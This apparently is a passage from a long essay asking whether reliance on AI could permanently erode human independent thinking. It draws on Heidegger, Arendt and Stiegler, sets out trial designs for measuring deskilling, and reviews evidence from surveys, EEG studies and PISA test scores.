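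The five risks that experts expected to be most severe without new measures were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. Loss of human agency was not among them. Experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from loss of agency at 5 to 10 per cent if practical measures were in place. That was lower than for the centralisation of power, at 11 per cent, and for dangerous capabilities and weapons, at 12 per cent each.

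Two of the five most severe risks in the survey are close to the mechanism Kulveit and colleagues describe. Experts estimated that, without new measures, competitive dynamics had a 16.6 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm and the centralisation of power an 18.0 per cent chance. But the survey defined competitive dynamics as a race that leads developers and states to release unsafe systems, which differs from ten banks dismissing their checkers.

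These percentages summarise beliefs, and Saeri and colleagues warn against treating them as real-world frequencies. People who agree to take part in a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. The scale may also have lowered the ratings for loss of agency, because a million deaths is easier to picture than a slow social change. Experts ranked overreliance on AI, a related risk, 20th for severity, but it came eighth when everyone in the survey could name the three risks that worried them most, without using the scale.

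The five-year limit matters even more for the slower routes, because a profession that stopped hiring beginners in 2025 would still have most of its experienced members in 2030.

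## The claim that humans could cease to be thinking beings

Some philosophers fear that human beings could stop thinking altogether and live on comfortably without noticing. No training could repair such a loss, whereas a profession that loses its experts can train new ones, even if it takes decades, as long as young people can still learn to think. The best-known statements of this fear date from the 1950s, when the alarming new machines were nuclear reactors, satellites and automated factories.

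### Heidegger on two kinds of thinking

In October 1955 the German philosopher Martin Heidegger gave a speech in his home town, Messkirch, to mark the 175th birthday of a local composer. In the speech, which appears as the "Memorial Address" in his *Discourse on Thinking*, he warned that people can sit through a memorial without thinking about anything, and then distinguished two kinds of thinking.

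Calculative thinking is working out how to achieve some purpose, taking the circumstances as given. A company choosing a supplier is calculating in this sense, even if it uses no numbers. Meditative thinking is considering what things mean, including the purposes that calculation takes for granted. A bail judge calculates when she estimates whether a defendant will come back to court, and meditates if she wonders what it means to lock up someone whom no court has convicted. Heidegger thought people needed both kinds, and that anyone could meditate in their own way with practice and patience.

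Heidegger feared that technology would dazzle people so much that they came to accept calculation as "the only way of thinking". They would then have thrown away their special nature as meditating beings, and even a society with many brilliant engineers could be thoughtless in this sense. He considered this loss a greater danger than a third world war.

The speech describes the loss in two ways that aren't quite consistent. Early on, Heidegger says that thoughtless people keep their capacity to think but let it lie fallow, as a farmer leaves a field unsown. Only ground where something could grow can lie fallow, so a motorway cannot. By the end, he speaks of people throwing their nature away. The difference matters a great deal because the first loss can be reversed, as a farmer can sow a fallow field the next spring.

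He thought it would be foolish to attack technology blindly. His remedy, which he called releasement, was to use devices while staying free enough of them to put them down. This is modest advice for such a large danger, especially since he believed that no organisation could slow or direct technical progress.

### Arendt on know-how without thought

Hannah Arendt, who had been Heidegger's student, worried more about speech. Arendt (1958), in *The Human Condition*, observed that physicists could prove their results in formulas and confirm them with working technology, but could no longer put them into ordinary words that made sense. She wrote that people might never be able to think and speak about things they could do, and would then need machines to think and speak for them. If know-how and thought had separated permanently, people would be slaves of their own know-how, at the mercy of any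 gadget they could build, however murderous. She said that nobody yet knew whether the situation was final.

Speech matters so much to Arendt because she thinks people make sense of what they do by talking about it with others. Margaret Canovan explains in her introduction to Arendt's book that without a shared world, people have only their own feelings and desires to guide them.

By thoughtlessness, which she distinguished from stupidity, Arendt meant recklessness, hopeless confusion, or the complacent repetition of "truths" that have become trivial and empty. Her most famous example came later, when she reported on the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who had organised the transport of Jews to Nazi death camps. Figueroa, in *I Am, But Do I Think?*, quotes her judgement that his only distinction was "a perhaps extraordinary shallowness". Historians such as Bettina Stangneth have since found evidence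 that Eichmann was a committed Nazi, so he may be a bad example. But it is easy to imagine an efficient official who never asks what his work does to people.

Physics offers a partial test of Arendt's fear. Physicists have used quantum mechanics with great success for a century while disagreeing about what it implies about the world. They can do far more with the theory than they can explain, yet they haven't stopped thinking, since they still argue about it. A gap between what people can do and what they can explain doesn't make them thoughtless unless they also stop caring about it.

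Arendt had a separate worry about automation, which she expected to empty the factories within a few decades. She thought it would free people from labour just when they had forgotten the higher activities that would make this freedom worth having. This is a problem for the common argument that delegation gives people time for better things, because people first have to know what those things are.

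### Stiegler on losing the knowledge of how to live

The French philosopher Bernard Stiegler started from Marx's account of factory workers. A weaver knows how to make cloth, but a worker who minds a power loom needs very little of that knowledge, because it is now in the machine. Stiegler called this loss of knowledge proletarianisation. *Manifesto 2010* (2010), by Ars Industrialis, a group he co-founded, applies the term to any case in which knowledge passes into a technique or machine and escapes the person who had it, so even a well-paid banker can be proletarianised.

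According to *The problem is proletarianisation, not capitalism*, Stiegler first used the idea of proletarianisation in 2001 and divided it into three kinds of loss from 2004. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he links each loss to a century. Workers lost the knowledge of how to make things in the nineteenth century, and consumers lost the knowledge of how to live in the twentieth, as when parents relied on television to keep their children occupied. In the twenty-first, he argues, people are losing theoretical knowledge because those with enough data think they no longer need to understand anything.

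This history is too simple. Factories also created mechanics and engineers, and far more people could read in 1950 than in 1850. Some of the evidence is also weak. According to the manifesto, Alan Greenspan, the former head of the American central bank, admitted to Congress that he had no theoretical knowledge of the financial system he was supposed to oversee. In fact, he admitted in 2008 that he had found a flaw in his view of how markets work. That is a smaller admission, and finding the flaw arguably required thought.

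Stiegler accepts that all knowledge depends on putting thoughts outside the head, for example in writing. His most useful idea is that a tool does harm when people put knowledge into it and never take it back in. A student who pastes a proof into her homework without being able to reproduce it, for instance, hasn't taken it back in.

He also holds that people can delegate analysis to machines but never interpretation, the choice between the possibilities that analysis opens up. This is more convincing as a claim about users than about software. A tenant who accepts a chatbot's reading of her tenancy agreement hasn't interpreted it herself. But if the claim means that software can't produce interpretations, it looks wrong, since a chatbot can interpret a poem or a tenancy agreement.

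Unlike the gloomier passages in Heidegger, this account suggests that the loss of thinking could be reversed. Stiegler (2018) wants automation to serve people's ability to break out of automatic routines, and the manifesto describes digital technology as both a poison and a remedy.

### The fear in the age of chatbots

Nir Eisikovits, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Boston, restated the fear for a general audience in Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat* (2023). He argues that the risk from AI is existential "in the philosophical rather than apocalyptic sense". In his view, humans are creatures that make judgements, about whom to hire or what to watch, and the fewer they make, the worse they will get at it. The species would survive, but its way of living would be poorer. Jacobin's *Movements Need the Critical Thinking That AI Destroys* (2026) applies the point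 to politics, arguing that people who fight oppression usually begin by reflecting on their own experience.

Eisikovits also wrote that AI performed specific tasks and was far from making broad judgements. That description is now badly out of date, but his argument doesn't depend on it, because a machine that can make broad judgements gives people more to hand over.

KunYuan, the founder of an AI company in Singapore, claims in a 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that AI could end the human future without killing anybody. KunYuan calls this "subjecthood death". Offices would still run and people would still sign documents, but those people would no longer form judgements, answer for them, or shape what happens next. KunYuan distinguishes formal participation, such as a judge signing an opinion that software researched and drafted, from substantive participation.

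KunYuan puts the danger before the decision, when AI defines the problem, selects the evidence and ranks the options. On this view, choosing from a list that somebody else prepared isn't judgement at all. That can't be right, because jurors exercise plenty of judgement even though prosecutors frame the charge, rules of evidence determine what they hear, and lawyers supply the arguments on both sides. The difference is probably that jurors can see two sides with opposing interests disagree, whereas an official with a single AI briefing has nothing to compare it with.

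The essay is itself a small example of delegation. KunYuan wrote it in Chinese and used AI to translate and refine it, but directed the argument and takes responsibility for its claims. Most people would say KunYuan did the thinking.

### Testing the argument

Between them, these writers suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Human beings are thinking beings.
2. They stay that way only if they keep thinking.
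3. Machines will take over so much thinking that people stop doing it.
4. Once people have stopped, they won't be able to start again.

If all four are true, humans could permanently cease to be thinking beings without dying out.

"Thinking being" can refer to an essence, an inborn capacity or a practice. An essence is what a thing must have to be what it is, as a triangle must have three sides. If thinking is the essence of human beings, humans can't cease to be thinking beings. They could only have descendants who weren't human. Few people would say that great-grandchildren who fell in love, told jokes and let computers make their decisions weren't human.

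An essence also has to allow for newborn babies and people with severe dementia. Figueroa replies that thinking is an innate capacity, and that someone who has lost it remains human because she once had it. This doesn't help with a child born with brain damage so severe that she never had the capacity. Followers of Aristotle have the better answer that a statement about a kind of creature can be true despite exceptions. For example, cats have four legs, even though some have three. But if every cat for a thousand years had three legs, people would eventually stop saying that cats have four.

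If "thinking being" refers to a capacity, the second premise is doubtful. Aristotle distinguished a child who could learn grammar, an adult who knows it, and an adult who is using it. Adults can lose what they know through lack of practice, but their children can still learn it because they don't inherit that lack of practice. For most of the five thousand years since people invented writing, hardly anybody could read, yet when schools opened, children from families who had never read learned to do so.

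Disuse can end an inborn capacity, but only over many generations. Most mammals make their own vitamin C. The distant ancestors of humans lost this ability through a genetic mutation, probably without much harm because they ate so much fruit. Something similar could in principle happen to thinking if machines protected people from the consequences of being bad at it. But the brain's abilities depend on a very large number of genes, and people also use many of them to make friends and bring up children. Such a loss would presumably take thousands of generations, and a thousand generations is about 25,000 years.

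A more serious possibility is that children keep the capacity but miss the time to develop it. From the late 1970s, schools in Nicaragua brought together deaf children who had never shared a language, and within a few years the pupils had created a new sign language. Ann Senghas and Marie Coppola (2001) found that those who joined young became more fluent than those who joined when older. So a lack of early practice can limit a person for life, but a group of children can build a capacity that nobody around them had. Nobody has shown that judgement has to develop by a certain age, as fluent language seems to.

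On the remaining reading, thinking is a practice. The second premise is then plainly true, since people who stop a practice no longer have it, and the argument depends on whether machines could make people stop thinking.

Calculation is fairly easy to hand over because someone else can use the result, but meditation in Heidegger's sense is not. A chatbot can write a moving paragraph about what a mother's death means, but the daughter hasn't thought about it until she does so herself. People can therefore neglect this kind of thinking, but strictly speaking they can't delegate it. Heidegger expected calculation to be the only kind of thinking people had left, but AI is taking over calculation first. That could give people more time to meditate, or they could end up doing neither. Arendt's remarks on labour suggest that free time alone won't determine which happens.

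A large decline in how often and how carefully people think is much more plausible than a complete end to thinking. Someone with a perfect adviser would still have to decide what to ask it, and would still think during a family argument or while lying awake at night. People also kept playing chess after computers became better at it.

### A species that could think but never did

Suppose machines handled everything and for centuries nobody thought about anything, though every child was still born able to learn to think. Philosophers could argue either way about whether these people were thinking beings.

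Humans who no longer thought would arguably still be thinking beings, because people normally classify creatures by what they can do. A parrot that spends its whole life in a small cage still belongs to a species that flies. The distinction also matters in practice, since a visitor who found these people would have a reason to teach their children that she wouldn't have with sheep. Heidegger compares this unused capacity to a fallow field, which can still grow crops, unlike a motorway.

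Those who say that humans would stop being thinking beings if they never used their capacity to think can also appeal to Aristotle, who argued that a good life consists in activity. Nobody would call someone happy if she had every virtue but slept through her whole life. Similarly, a capacity that no one has used for centuries does nothing for anyone's life, and eventually nobody would know it was there. It would be very odd to describe such creatures as beings that think.

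The first answer seems right about what kind of creature these people are, and the second about how they live. Critics of delegation don't need to show that human nature has changed, because a world in which nobody thinks would be a terrible loss either way. But if they give up that claim, they can only say that people would have lost a practice, which children could learn again if somebody taught them.

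### Whether anything would be ending

Andy Clark, one of the two philosophers who devised the example of Otto's notebook, argued in his 2003 book *Natural-Born Cyborgs* that humans have always been joined to their tools. If he is right, humans have never been unaided thinkers, so AI cannot put an end to unaided thinking.

The objection that people have always used tools works against anyone who imagines a pure human mind that machines are now invading, but not against Stiegler, who says much the same himself. Moore (2020) describes Stiegler's picture as a spiral, in which people invent tools and the tools then change their memory, attention and desires. Stiegler complains that the spiral has stopped improving people. A long history of tool use also doesn't make every tool good for people.

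Another reply is that Heidegger idealised the past. In his speech he laments that radio and television are closer to people than the fields around the farm and the customs of the village. But most farm workers of earlier centuries had little time to contemplate the meaning of things. Following village custom isn't obviously a way of thinking either, and Mill would have called it letting other people choose one's plan of life. Heidegger joined the Nazi party in 1933, which also makes many readers uneasy about his talk of native soil.

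Ancient Athens was not a golden age of thinking either. Figueroa reports that *philosophos* probably began as an insult for young men who studied too much and posed as sages. Most of them were citizens and had an education that women and non-citizens didn't get.

Heidegger can partly answer this objection, because he hoped for a new kind of rootedness and didn't ask anyone to return to rural life. His distinction between two kinds of thinking also doesn't depend on what village life was like. But the objection does weaken the claim that humans could "cease" to be thinking beings. If most people never had much opportunity for meditative thinking, they can't be about to lose it, and the complaint should be that technology may prevent them from gaining it. Nobody knows how much people in 1750 reflected on their lives, so nobody can say whether people reflect more or less now.

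People who are less worried about AI often say that thinking will continue in a different form. Writing changed how people think, and someone who compares answers from three AI systems and looks for the flaw in each is still thinking. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats every lost habit as a disaster, but it is too flexible, because any decline could be described as a change of form.

Arendt and Stiegler offer ways to tell the two apart. Arendt would ask whether people can still talk about what they are doing and make sense to one another. Stiegler would ask whether they reabsorb what they have put into the machine. The Go professionals who learned new moves from software and then played them against human opponents pass Stiegler's test. A judge who can explain a decision only by saying that the score was high fails both tests.

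### What would make the loss permanent

Arendt and Stiegler are more hopeful about recovery than their darkest sentences suggest. Arendt wrote that the general human capacities her book examined couldn't be "irretrievably lost" unless the human condition itself changed. She deliberately left thinking out of the book, which deals with labour, work and action. *Self-transcendence* suggests reading that book together with *The Life of the Mind* (1978), her later book about thinking. There she wrote that everybody has the faculty of thinking and that anybody, including scholars, can fail to think.

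A loss can be permanent for one person without being permanent for a society, because the next generation starts afresh. For a society never to recover, every later generation would have to fail too. Let $p_n$ be the chance that generation $n$ recovers the practice of thinking if no earlier one has. The chance that nobody ever does is

$$\prod_{n=1}^{\infty} (1-p_n)$$

If each generation has even a 1 per cent chance of recovery, the probability that nobody ever recovers is zero. At 1 per cent, the loss has about a 37 per cent chance of lasting 100 generations, but less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 500. If the chance of recovery instead starts at 10 per cent and halves with each generation, there is about an 81 per cent chance that nobody ever recovers. A loss can therefore last a very long time without being permanent. It can be permanent only if it makes recovery steadily less likely,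 and quickly enough that the chances for all future generations add up to a finite total.

According to KunYuan, one reason recovery might become less likely is that people who never formed a judgement of their own may not realise that anything is missing. Heidegger similarly thought that people in flight from thinking would deny it and point to all the research they were doing. Teachers who remembered another way of life would die, and a government or company that benefited from docile people might discourage anyone who tried to revive it.

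Other things would also make recovery more likely. Small children ask "why?" without any training. To be permanent, the loss would have to happen everywhere, because one community that kept the practice could teach the others, and some communities, such as the Amish, already refuse many technologies. Old books would still contain arguments for anyone who could read them. A chatbot that can do a teenager's thinking for her can also teach her to argue with it, if its owners allow this.

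Changing what children are born with would remove most of these ways to recover. Arendt noted in 1958 that some scientists already hoped to alter the size, shape and function of human beings. She thought that whether to use science this way was a political question that neither scientists nor professional politicians should decide alone.

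## What would count as evidence either way

A permanent loss of independent thinking would take generations, longer than any experiment could run. But it would have to begin with particular people getting worse at particular kinds of judgement, and researchers can test for that. They have to distinguish how well people do with a machine from how well they would do without it.

### Four effects of one tool

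Suppose a hospital gives some of its doctors software that suggests a diagnosis, and scores everyone's diagnoses out of 100. Doctors who have never had the software score 80. Doctors using it for the first time score 88, and those who have used it for months score 90. The hospital then takes the software away from a few of the long-term users, who score 74 without it.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, define four effects that clarify what these numbers measure. In a simplified version of their notation, $Y_t(a,b)$ is the average score in period $t$. Here $a$ is 1 if the doctors had the tool in every earlier period and 0 if they never had it, and $b$ is 1 if they have it in period $t$ and 0 if they don't.

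$$\tau_t = Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,0), \qquad \delta_t = Y_t(0,1) - Y_t(0,0)$$

$$\Delta_t = Y_t(1,1) - Y_t(0,1), \qquad \lambda_t = Y_t(1,0) - Y_t(0,0)$$

| Effect | What it measures | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Global ($\tau$) | Having the tool all along, against never having it | 90 − 80 = +10 |
| Immediate ($\delta$) | Using the tool for the first time | 88 − 80 = +8 |
| Habituation ($\Delta$) | Being used to the tool, against meeting it for the first time | 90 − 88 = +2 |
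| Skilling ($\lambda$) | Losing the tool after long use, against never having had it | 74 − 80 = −6 |

The software has improved the hospital's diagnoses by ten points but left the doctors six points worse without it. Only the improvement would show up in the hospital's ordinary records. The global effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, but nobody can work out the skilling effect from the other three. If the doctors who lost the software had scored 86 instead of 74, the rest of the table would be the same.

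Hernández-Orallo and Vold's test for atrophy leads to the same conclusion here, since the doctors gained ten points from the software and lose 16 when it is removed. But that test compares a doctor with her earlier self, while Wang and Baiocchi compare her with colleagues who didn't use the software. The difference matters for anyone who is still learning. If all the doctors scored 70 when they started, those who lost the software have still improved by four points, six fewer than their colleagues, so they have missed some learning rather than lost a skill.

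The signs of the other effects are useful too. If a tool does harm at first and good later, its users probably need a training period. If it helps at first and then helps less, it may be making them careless, or they may be ignoring it after too many false alarms. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing users to find out which.

### Staggered starts and stops

A trial can estimate all four effects only if it includes, at the same moment, people with different histories of having the tool. Wang and Baiocchi propose a design called the stepped double wedge, which randomly assigns people to have the tool throughout, never have it, or start using it or lose it at some point. With three periods, this makes six groups.

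| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Tool | Tool | Tool |
| Never | None | None | None |
| Starts in period 2 | None | Tool | Tool |
| Starts in period 3 | None | None | Tool |
| Stops in period 2 | Tool | None | None |
| Stops in period 3 | Tool | Tool | None |

In period 3, the skilling effect is the score of the group that has just lost the tool minus the score of the group that never had it. The immediate effect is the same difference for the group that has just started using the tool. Researchers can also pool groups that have had the same experience so far. In period 2, for instance, they can combine the people who will start in period 3 with those who never will.

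Some trials instead decide at random, case by case, whether the doctor sees the software's suggestion. This is convenient, but the same doctors then make both the aided and the unaided diagnoses. If using the software weakens their own skill, their unaided scores fall and the software looks better than it is. For example, if doctors score 90 with the software and their unaided score has fallen from 80 to 74, researchers could credit the software with adding 16 points when it adds ten.

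Wang and Baiocchi searched for randomised trials of algorithmic advice from January 2023 to June 2026 and found 274 that met their criteria. In every trial, at least some people used the tool more than once. Only 51 of the trials (18.6 per cent) examined whether the tool's effect changed with repeated use or lasted after people stopped using it, so the number that tested for lost skill is probably smaller. The typical participant made 28 decisions, which is hardly enough to lose a skill, and three-quarters of the trials took place in a laboratory or used invented cases. The count of 51 is approximate because an AI program did the first reading and Wang checked it alone, rejecting 43 of the 289 papers it had accepted.

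The double wedge needs many people because it divides them among so many groups. Wang and Baiocchi simulated users who become steadily more inclined to agree with the software. Their design needed at least 175 people when that tendency was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak, to estimate the software's overall benefit more accurately than case-by-case randomisation. The median trial in their review had 89 people.

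Sample size matters just as much when a study aims to show that a tool is harmless. If doctors' scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, a simple comparison needs about 100 doctors in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a six-point drop, and about 400 in each to detect a three-point drop. A small trial that finds no loss, like the Norwegian colonoscopy study of 13 doctors, may not rule out one large enough to matter to patients.

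The four effects still make sense for chatbots, but they are harder to estimate because the design assumes a fixed tool that recommends one action. A chatbot's answer depends on what the user types and what it has stored about her, and its maker may replace the model during the trial.

### What a drop leaves open

If a good trial finds the six-point drop, defenders of the software could still argue that the doctors know as much as ever but have stopped trying, which is roughly how the Polish colonoscopy team explained its own result. Researchers could test this by paying some of the doctors for accuracy after the software is removed, and if payment eliminates the drop, the cause was reduced effort.

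The drop might also be brief. Strictly, the skilling effect describes the first decision after the tool disappears, when people may be flustered or still looking where the suggestion used to be on the screen. Researchers should therefore test the doctors again after a week, a month and a year.

Adding a retraining group to the study would help to distinguish a rusty skill from a lost one. The researchers would give a refresher course to a random selection of the doctors who lost access to the software, and the same course to beginners. People usually relearn something faster than they first learned it, as Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in the 1880s by memorising lists of syllables. A doctor who returns to her earlier score of 80 after an afternoon has therefore kept most of what she knew, while one who needs as long as a beginner has kept very little.

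Researchers also need to find out whether the doctors have become worse at one task or at judging in general. This requires transfer tasks, which differ from the practised task by increasing amounts. A radiologist who has used software for chest scans could read scans of another organ, then decide whether a frail patient should have an operation and explain her reasons, and finally work through a dispute outside medicine. A drop on chest scans alone would be a professional problem, but a drop on all the tasks would be far more alarming and much closer to what the philosophers fear.

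The trial should also include trainees who use the software from their first day, because studying experienced doctors can only show whether they lose skills they already have. Ideally, researchers would follow both groups for years. Some hospitals will object to withholding a useful tool from trainees for that long, and if the tool improves diagnoses by ten points, that objection is serious. A compromise would be to give everyone the tool but withhold it on randomly chosen training days, which would test how much unaided practice people need.

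Existing studies fall far short of this. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed people at a German institute three times over six months. The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52 to 96 per cent. The study also reports that accuracy fell from 95 per cent on an easy problem to 48 per cent on a hard one, but these figures don't measure decline over time. Between 21 and 36 people took part in each round, and there was no comparison group, so the study can't show how AI affected them.

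Margondai and colleagues cite a study with a longer follow-up, in which drivers who relied more on satellite navigation had a steeper decline in spatial memory over three years. But only 13 drivers came back for the second test, and they had not been randomly assigned to use satellite navigation.

### Surveys and brain scans

Without long trials, people often cite weaker studies that seem to show the same loss of judgement. In Michael Gerlich's 2025 survey of 666 people, heavier users of AI tools offloaded more of their thinking and had lower critical-thinking scores. Margondai and colleagues report that the link was strongest among the youngest users. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) points out, these associations are cross-sectional, meaning that the data come from a single point in time.

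A link between heavy AI use and lower test scores can appear even if AI has no effect on anyone's thinking. Suppose half the population enjoys hard thinking and averages 80 on a test, while the other half avoids it and averages 60. If 30 per cent of the first half and 80 per cent of the second use AI heavily, heavy users will average about 65 and everyone else about 76. This ten-point gap comes entirely from who chooses to use AI. Gerlich found that offloading statistically accounted for much of the link, but that doesn't establish that offloading lowers scores, because a dislike of thinking could lead people both to offload and to score badly.

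Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 319 knowledge workers about 936 occasions when they had used generative AI. According to Margondai and colleagues, people with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking. This fits the experiments on cognitive surrender, but it relies on people's own descriptions of how much they thought, and someone who misses an error can't report having missed it. Less checking may also be sensible if the AI is usually right on that kind of task. The survey is evidence about how people use AI, but it didn't test what they could do without it.

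"Your Brain on ChatGPT", a 2025 preprint by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues, probably attracted the most attention of any study. The researchers used electrodes on the scalp (EEG) to record the brain activity of 54 people writing essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no help. Signals from different parts of the brain were least coordinated in the ChatGPT group. Most of that group also had trouble quoting from an essay they had just finished.

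Sam Gilbert, who studies cognitive offloading, explains in Nautilus' *AI Might Not Harm Us in the Way You Think* that such recordings don't reveal lasting harm because they only show how people approach one task at one moment. Someone's leg muscles are less active when she drives than when she walks, but a recording made in the car can't show whether her legs have weakened. Gilbert knows of no neural evidence that technology is damaging people's overall cognitive skills.

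The EEG study did include a closer test of the skilling effect. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session and swapped conditions. Some ChatGPT users now wrote alone, and their brain signals were weaker than those of people who had written alone before. But the group was very small, and this was their first unaided essay in the study, while the other group had practised for three sessions. In a published comment, Milan Stankovic and colleagues criticised the sample size, the EEG analysis and inconsistencies in the reported results.

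News coverage can make a good experiment sound like a long-term study. *Is artificial intelligence causing a rise in natural human stupidity?* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in the South China Morning Post, describes a study of 1,222 people in which AI harmed unaided performance "in the long run". The number of participants matches that of the three trials by Liu and colleagues, who tested people minutes after removing the assistant and did not test them again later.

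### Falling test scores

National test results avoid one of these weaknesses, because pupils take the tests without a chatbot. The best known come from the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. In 2025 PISA tested more than 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies. It also covers something close to judgement. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025* (2026), pupils at the top two levels in science can criticise methods and justify decisions in uncertain or unfamiliar situations.

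The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* reports that average mathematics scores in OECD countries fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025. Hasty reading, in which pupils read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled to 9 per cent between 2018 and 2025. The average reading score fell by 14 points after 2022, the largest drop between two rounds in PISA's history, according to *Teenagers' reading skills fall to record low*. Now, 46 per cent of pupils use a chatbot at least once a week to help them learn.

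The decline in student performance began before chatbots, although *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), from the teachers' federation Education International, lists excessive use of AI among the causes, along with shorter attention spans and too few teachers. OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* says that results in some countries have stagnated or fallen for well over a decade. The 2022 round showed a fall that the OECD called unprecedented and blamed only partly on Covid, as The Express Tribune's *Mathematics, reading skills in unprecedented decline in teenagers* (2023) reported. Most pupils sat those tests before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

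Ara's *Free fall in PISA tests* puts the fall in mathematics since 2022 at ten points. About half of the ten-year decline therefore happened before pupils had chatbots, so chatbots can't have caused that half, but they could have caused some of the rest. The decline was roughly twice as fast after 2022 as before, and the record drop in reading came just as chatbots spread through schools. But the pupils who took the test in 2025 were about ten years old when Covid closed their schools. PISA has had only one round since ChatGPT's release, and many different causes could explain a single drop.

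Comparing pupils within the 2025 round doesn't solve the problem. Ground News' *Global Reading Scores Plunge in 2025 PISA Results* reports that those who used AI for summarising, research and drafting scored lower in science, but pupils who find reading hard have more reason to ask for a summary. The OECD says the relationship depends on the task and on how pupils use the AI. In May 2027 it will publish further results on learning with digital tools. A better test would compare similar schools that adopted chatbots at different times, preferably where a rule or lottery set the timing rather than teachers' enthusiasm.

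Adults' skills show a similar pattern. In the OECD's survey of adult skills, literacy improved over about ten years in Finland and Denmark, stayed the same in 14 other countries and declined in 11, according to Prof G Media's *Is AI Making Us Dumb?*. Interviewers collected the later results mainly in 2022 and 2023, so few of the adults could have used chatbots for long. Intelligence test scores, which rose for most of the twentieth century, had also begun to stagnate or fall in several rich countries by 2018, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes. A study it cites, by Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg, found the decline among Norwegian brothers with the same parents, which suggests a change in their surroundings rather than their genes. Evidently, something in modern life other than chatbots can lower people's scores.

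### How two reviews read the record

The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, says only that AI may harm critical thinking "in some contexts". It calls the research nascent and finds little evidence on long-term use, so policymakers can't yet tell a temporary adjustment from a lasting change. This seems about right, although the report understates the Polish colonoscopy result. It says that doctors' ability to detect tumours fell by about 6 per cent, but the detection rate fell by six percentage points, or about a fifth of the original rate.

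Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI making us stupid?*, are more definite about skills. People acquire skills through practice, so handing the practice to AI will "almost certainly" interfere with learning them, and may cause existing skills to decay. They make a similar point about knowledge. In an experiment by Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun, people learned about a topic with either a search engine or an AI, then advised a friend without help. Those who used AI spent less time learning, learned less and gave advice that readers found less helpful.

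The evidence is more reassuring about basic abilities such as working memory and attention. Decades of research on brain training have found that practice improves the trained task and little else. If years of effort can't raise these abilities much, letting a machine do some of the work may not lower them much either.

That inference is reasonable but not certain, because an ability that is hard to raise above its normal level could still be damaged. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that schooling seems to change basic abilities modestly, and they leave open what AI might do to young children or over decades. They also cite the Polish study as evidence that experts' skills decay, but don't discuss the Norwegian one. Scientific American quotes Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, as saying that more studies are needed to confirm the effect. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review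 that searched for evidence against the worry, says that nobody has verified whether results from automated detection apply to generative AI.

Cash and colleagues expect any damage to be limited to the skills that people hand over. That is reassuring for a tool that finds tumours, but less so for a chatbot, which one person may use for her work, her tax return and a quarrel with her sister. She could lose a little judgement in each area even if her working memory was unaffected. The most important use of the transfer tasks would probably be to test whether this happens.

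### Testing institutions

Assessing a society's capacity for independent judgement requires different evidence from assessing an individual's, because the society's capacity can decline even when no individual's skill does. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that individual habits can add up to changes in teams and whole societies, but it describes the effect on shared knowledge as speculation among researchers.

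Researchers could at least test institutions by assigning whole hospitals or courts at random and measuring the performance of both the institution and its members. This would avoid the double wedge's assumption that one doctor's experience doesn't affect another's decisions, which is rarely true in a hospital, where doctors talk at lunch and train the same juniors. Only 11 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review randomised groups in this way.

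Organisations could also collect evidence without a formal trial. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", which check whether staff rely too heavily on AI. For example, a court could switch off its risk scores for an unannounced week each year and record whether the judges can still decide cases, whether anyone can explain the previous month's decisions to a defence lawyer, and how long the work takes to return to normal. If these results got worse year after year while the judges' individual test scores stayed the same, the court would be losing something that no test of individuals could detect.

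### What no measurement can settle

Measurement can settle more of the dispute than people sometimes assume. The hospital's doctors score 90 for accuracy with the software, 74 when they lose it and 80 if they have never had it. If the software is unavailable for a share $q$ of cases, the hospital averages $90 - 16q$, which beats 80 as long as $q$ is below 62.5 per cent. Below that threshold, on average accuracy alone, the hospital should keep the software even if its doctors get worse at working without it. Mistakes during an outage might be especially harmful, but researchers can estimate that harm too.

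If the software never fails, the six-point drop harms no patient, and people will disagree about whether it matters. Mill would say that the doctors have given up part of what makes a human life go well, while an instrumentalist would say that they have given up a burden. A defender of the extended mind could accept every number and still count 90 as the doctors' own score. No trial will settle which of these views is right, or how much accuracy to give up to honour a defendant's claim to a human decision. Evidence can't fully test the claim about human nature either, because people have to agree on what a thinking being is before they can look for signs that one has disappeared.

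| Claim | What would support it | What would count against it | What exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals lose skills | A drop in unaided performance, compared with people who never had the tool, that persists for a year despite pay for effort and a refresher course | Large, long trials that rule out any drop big enough to matter, or find a gain | Short trials with losses when AI gave answers and some gains when it coached; two colonoscopy studies with different results; very little beyond a few months |
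| People stop using skills they still have | People who can catch an error alone but miss it with the tool, and miss more the longer they use it | Users who get better at rejecting wrong answers with experience | Good evidence from single sessions, such as Shaw and Nave's; few trials of how behaviour changes, as Wang and Baiocchi found |
| A society loses the capacity | Institutions that can't decide, explain or correct decisions when a system fails, and recover more slowly each year | Institutions that pass unannounced drills, keep training beginners and often overturn the system's decisions | Mathematical models, falling activity on Stack Overflow and isolated cases such as Fogbank; no direct measurement |
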